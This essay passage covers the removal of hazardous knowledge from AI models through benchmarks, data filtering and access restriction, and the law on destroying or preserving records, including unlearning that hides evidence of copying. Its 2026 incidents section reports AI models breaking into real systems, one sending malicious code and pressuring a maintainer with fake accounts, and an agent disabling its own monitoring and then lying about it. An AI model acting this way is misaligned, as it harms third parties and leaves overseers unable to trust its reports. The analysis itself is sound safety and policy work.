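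## Judging whether knowledge is too dangerous to keep

Dorian could point to three newspaper articles and explain how they were hurting him. A request to make a model forget how to create a biological weapon instead targets an ability, which the model may have learned from thousands of textbooks and journal articles that anyone can lawfully read. Developers worry most about biology, chemistry and computer attacks, because a few skilled people in these fields can do enormous damage and a chatbot could give some of that skill to many more.

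The woman on the patients' forum can object to a chatbot's use of her posts even if they stay online, because they are about her. Nobody has that kind of claim over virology, so the case for removing knowledge of it from a model depends on whether removal would prevent harm. Only a policy can define such a target, as Yoon and colleagues argue, so a developer has to judge whether the removal worked by testing what the model can still do.

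### Five questions about a dangerous subject

Developers have no agreed test for these decisions, but five questions cover the main considerations. These questions mostly come up separately in research papers and company announcements.

The worse the harm that knowledge could cause, the less evidence a developer should need before making a model forget it. Someone who learns to pick locks might rob a few houses, but someone who made a dangerous virus could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it.

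The developer should also ask how much the model adds to what a determined person could already find in a library or with a search engine. Even a small addition matters if the harm is severe enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths each year rises by

(0.0002 − 0.0001) × 1,000,000 = 100

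Removing dangerous knowledge from a model saves nobody if an attack is just as likely without the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests found Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". That is a strong reason to restrict Fable 5, but it wouldn't justify removing biology from a small model that can only repeat a textbook.

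The decision also depends on whether the developer can separate the dangerous part of a subject from the useful part, and the two can be closely mixed. Constantin points out that scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

Some people need dangerous knowledge to protect others. In 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations early access to a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and TechSpot reports that they found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. A model made to forget how attackers break into computers would have helped them much less.

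The last question is whether the developer will publish the weights. If it keeps them on its own servers, it can filter answers, watch for misuse and change the filters later. If it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, users can strip out the filters and the developer can't recall the copies.

### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024, became a common way to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but harmless in itself, so that publishing the test wouldn't teach anyone to make a weapon. One question asks which type of virus efficiently carries genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, a fact that a doctor developing a gene therapy would also want to know.

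The test was easy to game. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, without seeing the others.

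A low score on these stricter versions is reasonable evidence that a model lacks a body of facts. But building a weapon also takes laboratory skill and the ability to fix what goes wrong, so a high score is much weaker evidence that the model could help someone build one.

### Leaving dangerous texts out of training

Exclusion became attractive because removing dangerous knowledge after training worked badly. Developers could make a model fail WMDP, but a few hundred steps of further training usually brought the knowledge back. O'Brien and his colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model that had never learned the material would still lack it after further training.

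The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the data for a final stage of training. In a weaker version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it.

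On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did a little better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes work out the answer by comparing the options. Tests of general knowledge, common sense, and high school and college biology showed little or no loss. But a college biology test wouldn't show whether a model had lost something that only a virologist needs, and a filter that discards one document in twelve must discard many harmless ones.

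Anthropic tried exclusion too. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score every training document for dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. The filtered model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the share of its knowledge that survived was

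(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

so the filter removed about a third. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and natural science showed no significant drop. The result is encouraging but modest, because the unfiltered model barely beat guessing in the first place.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding a larger model as a second check. It had been the best at spotting dangerous text in trial documents, but to their surprise, the model trained on the data it helped filter did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the trial documents, which AI models had written, were too unlike real web pages. A filter that does well in trials may not work on real data, so a developer should test the model trained on the filtered data.

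Filtering out a whole document because one sentence is dangerous also discards the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. If a politician's biography has one paragraph about her cancer treatment, their method keeps the biography but stops the model from learning from the medical words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject that the model should keep.

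The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, whereas filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30. The model scored around chance on medical exam questions, while its scores in biology and other subjects didn't noticeably fall. This is the best evidence that a developer can separate two closely related subjects, although a whole field like medicine is probably easier to recognise than the small part of virology that worries people.

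In Rathi and Radford's experiments, both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. This is surprising, since a more capable model should be better at working out what its training data left out. But their models were far smaller than today's leading chatbots, so the trend may not continue.

Removing material from training data seems to work better for facts than for habits. When other researchers removed toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to describe a laboratory technique but very little to be rude.

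### How long the ignorance lasts

Knowledge removed from an open-weight model has to stay removed even when people try to train it back in. O'Brien's filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text related to the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. They also did not regain the knowledge after further training on harmless encyclopedia text, which undid another safeguard.

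Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for 10,000 training steps would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated the objection that so little computing is easily affordable, and think that suitable training data would be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material would take more expertise. This is a good argument about amateurs, but it is weaker for a government weapons laboratory, which already employs experts.

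Maiwald and colleagues studied a different kind of AI, which learns from protein sequences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models are small, and their developers usually publish the weights. Some developers already leave hazardous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, which trained on genomes, excluded those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

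To measure what this kind of exclusion achieves, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in their training data. Larger models made better predictions about mutations for all proteins. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99 percent as much on other proteins. Further training restored the filtered models' lost performance on viral proteins, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

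The averages also hid large differences between virus families. In one test, a single family accounted for roughly three quarters of the loss, and in another, the filter hardly affected some families. A developer should check the particular hazard it is worried about, because a good average score could come almost entirely from other viruses.

Excluding material from training also doesn't stop a model from using documents it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics made them fail even though the summaries contained the answers. However, no safeguard withstood the combination of further training and supplied documents.

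A model made to forget dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone supplies a paper that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because someone who can find the paper can also read it. This is only partly convincing, since a novice may not understand the paper and a chatbot could explain it. Their test couldn't measure that kind of help, because they deliberately wrote questions that a nonexpert could easily answer with the summary provided.

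### Restricting users instead of removing knowledge

A developer that keeps its weights private can let some people use a dangerous ability and stop everyone else. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it says are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work on computer defence or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had already introduced three levels of access for security teams, because the same skill that lets them find and fix a flaw lets an attacker exploit it.

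Archivists similarly keep sensitive files but close them to most readers. This restriction, like a filter, is easy to lift. Anthropic can approve another laboratory for access, whereas a developer that had trained a model without virology would have to teach it the subject.

The restriction still inconveniences people with ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first such pair in June, acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they would intervene in less than 5 percent of sessions. At first, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a weaker model.

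Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the rules, which cut blocked biology questions by about 85 percent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

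By November, Fable's safeguards seemed to hinder general scientific work only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the safeguards. Virologists and toxicologists probably lose far more than this test can measure, because even the narrower August rules barred much of their work. They can apply for access if they belong to a recognised institution, but a student without an employer may have nowhere to apply.

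Restriction also depends on the safeguards holding. Anthropic says its greatest concern is a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous subject despite the filters. The weights still contain the knowledge, so anyone who stole them would get it too. The company also has to monitor the users it trusts, and by default it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in its model may therefore end up storing more data about its customers.

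Researchers are working on ways to combine restricting access with removing knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines knowledge of a subject to one part of a model's weights during training. The developer can then delete that part from a copy of the model, keeping the original for approved users and giving everyone else the copy. So far the evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects, such as Spanish.

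*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to use it only when the developer's software adds a hidden marker to the conversation. The method probably wouldn't work for open-weight models, because anyone running the model could add the marker.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third arrangement, in which a developer trains one model without the dangerous knowledge and connects it to a restricted database when a trusted user logs in. This would make use of a weakness they found in their own filter, which is that the model can still use documents it is given. Anyone who stole the weights would get only the model without the dangerous knowledge, and the developer could cut off a user's access to the database at any time. The arrangement would suit facts better than skills, because reading about laboratory work doesn't give a model years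 of practice at solving the problems that come up in it.

### Who draws the line

A few companies now decide what most people can ask the best AI models about biology, and they say little about how they decide. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for an open-weight model, but not what specifically it removed.

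A censor could use the same methods. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a simple list of forbidden words can remove a historical event from training data, while AI-based filters can remove a whole viewpoint. Someone who quietly edited a public dataset could also shape the models other developers train on it.

Defenders of filtering can reply that the papers are still in libraries. A historian can read them there, but this becomes less reassuring as people rely on chatbots for more of what they know. A better reply would be to let outsiders check the filter. The developer could publish the categories it removes and the reasons. It shouldn't publish the list of removed documents, because that would show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs out of caution. An independent reviewer could privately inspect a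 sample of the removed documents for any that shouldn't be there, such as reports critical of the developer or of a government.

### Three subjects compared

Applying the five questions to three subjects gives three different answers.

| Question | Making a virus spread more easily | Finding flaws in software | High school chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | It could kill millions | It ranges from theft to hospitals losing their computers | Usually minor |
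| What does the model add? | Possibly a lot, if it is a leading model | Speed and scale | Almost nothing |
| Can the developer separate it? | Partly | Hardly, because it depends on understanding code | No |
| Who needs it for defence? | A small number of laboratories | Anyone who maintains software | Doctors, firefighters, teachers |
| If the weights stay private | Restrict to approved laboratories | Restrict the strongest abilities to approved defenders | Keep |
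| If the developer publishes the weights | Exclude from training | Delay publication if the ability is strong | Keep |

Exclusion is most justified in the virus case, because the harm is extreme and few people would miss the knowledge. It is worth doing even though a determined expert could reverse it, since stopping most amateurs still reduces the number of people who might try.

Deciding what a model should forget is harder for software security, because removing everything useful to an attacker would probably make the model a worse programmer and leave the people who fix flaws without its help. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws, its main decision is when to release them. Defenders who get the model some months before everyone else can repair many of the flaws before attackers can download it.

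## Wrongdoing: when the law orders deletion and when it forbids it

A developer may be protecting the public when it keeps virology out of its model, but it may be protecting itself when it deletes the record of what its model did or which books it trained on. Courts and regulators have ordered some companies to destroy data and models, and forbidden others to destroy anything. Governments faced the same problem with paper and videotape, and officials in three countries destroyed records that other people turned out to need.

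### Queensland's Heiner documents

In November 1989 the head of Queensland's family services department asked Noel Heiner, a retired magistrate, to investigate the management of the John Oxley Youth Centre, which detained young people. Heiner collected tapes, transcripts and notes, some of them potentially defamatory. A new government took office in December, and in January 1990 its legal adviser, the Crown Solicitor, recommended ending the inquiry because the law didn't protect Heiner or his witnesses from lawsuits. He saw no problem with destroying the material, as long as nobody had started a case that required it.

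Day and Lawson (2014), in *The Destruction of the ‘Heiner Documents’ and the Accountability of Cabinet*, describe what happened next. On 8 February a solicitor for the centre's manager asked for the allegations against his clients. On 16 February the Crown Solicitor advised that the state's archives law covered the documents, and that the government probably couldn't keep them out of court. The cabinet's office sent them to the State Archivist on 23 February, with a letter saying that the government no longer needed them, and the Archivist approved their destruction the same day. On 5 March the cabinet decided to destroy them. Its briefing said that destruction "would reduce risk of legal action", and that solicitors had asked for the documents but hadn't yet gone to court. Officials shredded them on 23 March.

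The centre's staff lost the chance to see what others had said about them. Parliament of Australia's *The Heiner Affair* records claims that the documents also included allegations of child abuse. A state inquiry in 2013 found no factual basis for suspecting that the cabinet had covered up abuse, but it found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the cabinet had meant to keep the documents out of an expected court case. It referred the matter to prosecutors, but doubted that a conviction would survive an appeal.

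The ministers replied that they had relied on their lawyer's advice that nothing prevented the destruction while nobody was suing. A committee of the Parliament of Australia contrasted their treatment with that of Douglas Ensbey, a pastor charged with cutting up pages that were evidence of child abuse. A jury convicted him in 2004, and Queensland's Court of Appeal held that he could be guilty even though no case had begun when he cut them up.

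Day and Lawson thought a later cabinet could do the same. A 2002 law had made the State Archivist independent of ministers in decisions about destroying records, but the Archivist could still approve a cabinet's request, and the cabinet papers explaining it would stay closed for years.

### The CIA's interrogation tapes

In 2002 CIA officers videotaped their interrogations of two terrorism suspects, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some of the 92 tapes showed waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. The officers filmed partly because Abu Zubaydah had been badly hurt during his capture, and they wanted a record of his medical care in case he died.

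The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued in 2004 for records of how the government treated detainees. In *Opinion and Order* (2011), Judge Hellerstein recounts that he told the CIA three times in 2004 and 2005 to search for such records and either produce or identify them. The CIA never mentioned the tapes. On 8 November 2005 an officer abroad asked for permission to destroy them. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, agreed, writing that there was no legal requirement to keep them. The tapes had been destroyed by the next day. Rodriguez acted against the advice of agency lawyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. won’t charge CIA officers in destruction of tapes* (2010).

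Internal emails show what people at the agency had to gain from destroying the tapes. According to one, Rodriguez said that any trouble over the destruction would be nothing compared with the damage if the public saw the tapes. According to another, an official who figured prominently in them "clearly would want the tapes destroyed".

The CIA defended the destruction by saying that written reports already described the interrogations in detail. A CIA lawyer who watched the tapes in late 2002 had concluded that the reports were accurate. But when the agency's inspector general reviewed the tapes in 2003, his staff counted 83 uses of the waterboard and found that interrogators had poured on much more water than the Justice Department's legal opinion described. They also found that eleven tapes were blank. After the CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005, no outsider could check whose impression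 was right.

A special prosecutor investigated for almost three years and charged nobody over the destruction. Hellerstein held that the CIA should have disclosed the tapes, but he declined to find it in contempt because the groups suing had already obtained nearly everything a contempt finding could give them. He made the agency pay their legal costs. Under new CIA rules, an agency lawyer who hears of a plan to destroy records that may bear on a case must tell staff in writing to keep them until the general counsel decides. The groups objected that Rodriguez would have ignored these rules too. Hellerstein expected the rules to deter people, but the objection has force, since a written rule cannot stop an official who controls the only copies.

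### The Windrush landing cards

The "Windrush generation" are people who moved from the Caribbean to Britain in the decades after the Second World War. Many of them never received papers proving their right to stay. In the 2010s the government began requiring proof of immigration status from people who wanted jobs, homes or hospital treatment. Some of the Windrush generation lost all three, and the Home Office locked up others or threatened to deport them.

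By then the UK Border Agency had destroyed old landing cards that recorded people's arrival. The Independent reports that the "business case" was approved in June 2009, under a Labour government, and that the operational decision came in October 2010, when Theresa May was home secretary. Alan Johnson, who was home secretary for most of the time between, told the BBC's *Windrush* that it was an administrative decision and that he hadn't known about it. When an MP asked which minister had signed it off, the minister Caroline Nokes named nobody in her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2018). She said that staff would have destroyed any Windrush papers under the retention periods for the larger collections that contained them.

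People still disagree about how much evidence was lost with the cards. A former Home Office employee told reporters that staff could no longer search them, so people who had lived in Britain for 45 years received a letter saying that the department had "no trace" of them. The Home Office answered that a card showed when someone arrived, not that they had stayed. Another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament says that most Commonwealth citizens never had to fill one in before the Immigration Act 1971 took effect. But the law protected people who had settled by 1 January 1973, so a card showing that someone arrived in 1962 would have helped them show that they qualified.

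The lost cards were not the main cause of the scandal. The official *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020) describes a 72-year-old Jamaican woman who asked the Home Office to confirm her status in August 2008, while the cards still existed. Officials accepted that she had come before 1973 but refused her for lack of proof, and she left the country. In its 2006 instructions, the department had warned officials that such applicants might have no documents. It still demanded evidence from them, and later destroyed some of the evidence it held itself.

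The Home Office also said that data protection law forbade it to keep the cards longer than necessary. Boyd, Woollard and colleagues (2018), in *The destruction of the ‘Windrush’ disembarkation cards*, reply that the law allowed organisations to keep personal records for historical research. They estimate that the cards covered about half a million migrants, whose health and later lives researchers could have studied. *Windrush landing cards destruction* (2020), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the destruction may itself have broken the duty to hold adequate data about people. Nobody seems to have tested that argument, and the firm found no sign that the regulator had investigated.

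### Stopping destruction in time

The cases suggest that a legal hold must take priority over any deletion schedule or approval, and must start early. If the duty to keep evidence begins only when someone files a lawsuit, anyone who expects one has a reason to destroy the evidence first. The rule in *Zubulake*, which applies once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, would have covered the Heiner documents from the day the solicitor wrote, if not earlier. The CIA was already in court when it destroyed its tapes.

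Whoever gains from the loss of a record shouldn't decide alone whether to delete it. The FBI's files showed that a second person's approval isn't enough if that person doesn't examine the record. Queensland's cabinet did get an archivist's approval, but the archivist took less than a day to give it.

Both rules are harder to apply when officials destroy records under an approved schedule. Schedules exist partly to stop officials from choosing embarrassing files to destroy, and nobody has shown that the Border Agency destroyed the landing cards to hide anything. It could not have known in 2009 what papers a government would demand in 2014. If courts treated every scheduled destruction as suspicious, agencies would keep everything. The fairer criticism is that an office should suspend its schedule once it learns that people use the records to prove their rights, and the 2006 instructions should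 have prompted somebody to ask whether people were using the cards that way.

Privacy is a better reason to seal records than to destroy them. Heiner's witnesses had spoken without legal protection, and the CIA said the tapes put its officers in danger. In both cases a *sealed copy*, kept out of use under restricted access, could have protected people while a court decided whether anyone needed the evidence. The protection would have been imperfect, because a court might have opened the Heiner tapes, and witnesses who foresaw that might have said less.

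### Regulators that order companies to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sometimes orders companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. In a University of Washington School of Law podcast, the legal scholar Jevan Hutson counted "upwards of nine" such orders since 2019.

The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of using customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly asking them, and of keeping the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. In 2022 the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, had to delete data it had collected without parents' permission and any algorithms it had built from that data.

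The main argument for destroying the whole model is that the company would otherwise keep what it gained. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would still have owned the product they made possible, and other companies would learn that they could take data without permission and keep what they built with it. Destroying the model also spares the regulator from having to judge whether a technical fix has removed the data's influence.

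Destroying a model also hurts users who have done nothing wrong, and the penalty can be out of proportion. Everalbum's pictures were central to its face recognition, so the order destroyed roughly what the company had gained by deceiving people. A large chatbot, however, might have learned from a million websites, including one its developer had no right to use. Destroying it would be a huge penalty for misusing a small part of the training data, and a regulator that has only this remedy may do nothing.

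In *Forget Me Not*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that the remedy should match the seriousness of the violation, ranging from targeted unlearning to destruction of the model. Hutson says that state attorneys general often hear from companies that removing data from a model is impossible. He thinks the research shows otherwise, although the methods differ in cost and certainty. He is less impressed by filters, because a company that uses them still benefits from data it collected illegally.

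Unlearning may not satisfy every law. The EU AI Act sets quality standards for the data used to train "high-risk" systems. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) interprets these as rules about the dataset, so that changing the model afterwards would not fix a breach. It leaves open whether a developer that repairs its dataset must also remove the bad data's influence from models it has already trained.

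A destruction order can also conflict with someone else's lawsuit in which the model may be evidence. A regulator should therefore confirm that the company has no duty to preserve the model, or have an outsider hold a sealed copy until that lawsuit ends.

### The pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful "fair use", but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of more than seven million pirated copies. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, once the judgment was final and no other legal duty required it to keep them.

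The agreement doesn't require Anthropic to delete or change its models. This follows from Alsup's ruling, because the unlawful act was keeping pirated copies, and Anthropic said it had not used them in any model it released commercially. An author who objects to AI training itself will find this unsatisfying, but she would first have to show that training is unlawful.

The exception for other legal duties matters because authors could still sue over what Anthropic's models write, which the settlement doesn't cover. In such a case, the pirated files would help to test the company's statement about how it had used them. Destroying the files is the right way to end the settled case only when nobody else is likely to need them.

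### The chats that OpenAI had to keep

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, saying that ChatGPT had been trained on its articles and sometimes reproduced them. The newspaper wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often this happened. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

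The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It left out ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions and business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI said it kept the saved chats apart from its other data and let only a small legal and security team see them.

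The newspaper's side argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation, so the remaining chats would understate the problem. OpenAI called this speculation. It had promised users that deleted chats would disappear within 30 days, and many had told ChatGPT about their health or their marriages on that understanding. Some users tried to join the case to object, but Wang denied their requests. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order.

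In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement to end the preservation order. OpenAI no longer had to save chats deleted after 26 September, but it had to keep those it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts that the news organisations identified. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Those conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order.

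The newspaper had a good reason to want deleted chats, but the order was much broader than that reason required. For four and a half months it overrode the choices of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case. If the woman from the patients' forum had asked ChatGPT about her symptoms that July and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have kept it. A random sample of deleted chats, with names removed, would probably have answered the newspaper's question with far less harm to privacy. A court that needs more than a sample should at least set an end date and make the company tell users, when they press "delete", that their chats will be kept.

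### How unlearning can hide evidence

A model's own outputs can show what it trained on. *The New York Times* attached to its complaint a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages from its articles. Such passages are convincing because chance can hardly explain them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which has never seen an article can guess each next word correctly 30 percent of the time. The probability that it would produce 50 words in a row is

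0.3⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000000000000000000000000007

A model that had memorised the article might get each word right 99 percent of the time, and would then recite the passage in most attempts:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Now suppose that the developer runs an unlearning method that lowers the figure for each word to 80 percent:

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014

The model would recite the passage about once in 70,000 attempts, and the newspaper's lawyers could type prompts for weeks without finding an example. But it still predicts the article far better than a model that never saw it, so most of the article's influence remains. An unlearning method can therefore remove much more of the evidence of copying than of the benefit.

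Specialists have subtler tests, which compare how well a model predicts a text with how well it predicts similar texts that it can't have seen. Unlearning weakens these tests too, but it can go too far. Marino and colleagues describe "over-forgetting", in which a model becomes so unnaturally bad at predicting a text that the poor predictions reveal the text was once in the training data.

The best check is to compare the changed model with the old one, which is possible only if somebody has kept the old version. Hutson and colleagues cite research showing that the differences between two versions can reveal which data the developer removed. They rightly mention this as a privacy risk, because a stranger with both versions might learn whose data was removed. A court could use the same comparison to show that a developer had unlearned a novelist's books the week after her lawyer wrote.

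The training files are even better evidence, and developers delete those too. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two collections of books that it had taken from the pirate library LibGen. It told authors who sued that it had stopped using them, and later argued that its reasons for the deletion were confidential legal matters. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. Companies routinely delete unused files, and the authors may find nothing improper. But they now have to work out OpenAI's motives from old messages, when they could have examined the files.

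A developer can still unlearn material from the public version of a model during a dispute, as long as it first seals a copy of the old weights, the forget set and a note of what it did and when. If it can't lawfully keep the files, it could keep a list of titles with a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An author's expert could then check whether a particular pirated file had been in the collection without anyone storing the book. The titles would still matter because a hash only matches an exact copy.

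### What the EU AI Act makes companies record

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help officials judge asylum claims, to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system behaves. Logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, says otherwise.

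These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's logging rules would not cover most of the disputes described here. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so the Act doesn't make OpenAI log its conversations with ordinary users. Six months of logs is also short for anyone who discovers a problem later. If an AI system wrongly marks someone as an illegal immigrant in 2028, she might not find out until she applies for a pension. The Windrush generation needed records that were forty or fifty years old.

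The Act also addresses the destruction of evidence. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the developer must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Unlearning the behaviour that caused the incident would be one such alteration.

### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI models caused real harm or came close to it, and investigators could explain what happened only because someone had kept the evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests they had been told were simulations. It concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had not tried to conceal what they did. Both conclusions required transcripts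 of what the models saw, wrote and did at each step, because the damage alone could not support them.

In a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less. These comparisons required the original scenario and a working copy of the model that had misbehaved. If Anthropic had overwritten Mythos 5 with a better-behaved version in July, nobody could have tested whether ignorance about the target explained the attack.

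Investigators also can't rely on the system's own account. In October, OpenAI described an agent that weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The obvious way to catch such a lie is a log the agent can't edit.

An incident can also go undiscovered for months. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age) reports that the government heard about it only in September. If the logs had been subject to the 30-day limit that OpenAI applies to deleted chats, they would have been gone by then. A developer that suspects an incident should therefore seal the transcripts, the settings and the exact model version before it repairs anything.

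## Weighing the reasons against each other

An investigator may need the logs of an AI accident, while patients whose names appear in those logs want the developer to delete them. Both have good reasons, so whoever decides needs a way to weigh them against each other. A developer could rank the reasons in a fixed order, give each one a score, or ask whether the removal is proportionate to its purpose.

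### A fixed order

Under a fixed order, the highest-ranked reason that applies settles the request. Legal holds would come first, then people's legal rights, then everything else, such as history, usefulness and cost. Staff could apply the ranking quickly, and people could predict the result. It would also protect those with little influence, because a company couldn't argue that its own convenience outweighed somebody's right.

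Under a strict ranking, once a higher reason applies, the ones below it count for nothing, however strong they are. Such a ranking would support the order that made OpenAI save deleted chats, even if saving a sample would have been enough.

A ranking also doesn't settle cases where both sides have a legal right, as when a man's privacy conflicts with a newspaper's freedom of expression. People would then put their effort into arguing that their own interest belonged in a higher category.

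The approach works best for legal holds, because obeying a hold that turns out to be unnecessary only postpones the decision, usually by some months, whereas ignoring a hold can destroy evidence for good.

### Scores and weights

A developer could instead score each reason from 0 to 10, multiply the scores by weights and compare the totals. Suppose it gives the woman's request about her forum posts 7 for the harm to her, 2 for the historical value of the posts and 8 for the cost of removing them. If harm has a weight of 3 and the other reasons have a weight of 1, the totals are

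for removing: 3 × 7 = 21

for keeping: (1 × 2) + (1 × 8) = 10

and the woman wins. If the developer raises the weight of cost to 3, the total for keeping becomes 2 + 24 = 26, and she loses. Nothing about her, the posts or the model has changed. A developer that sets the weights can largely choose the answer, and the arithmetic makes its choice look neutral.

A weighted sum also counts every reason in every case, which is often wrong. Under its appraisal policy, the US National Archives doesn't add up points, and it considers the volume of records only when their archival value is marginal. Clearly valuable files don't become less valuable because there are many of them. No fixed weight for volume can express that rule, because the weight would have to be zero for most records and higher for a few.

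The best argument for scoring is consistency. Two reviewers who fill in the same form are more likely to agree, and when they don't, others can see where they differ. The National Archives gets much of that benefit by having its appraisers answer the same list of questions in words rather than scores.

### The proportionality test

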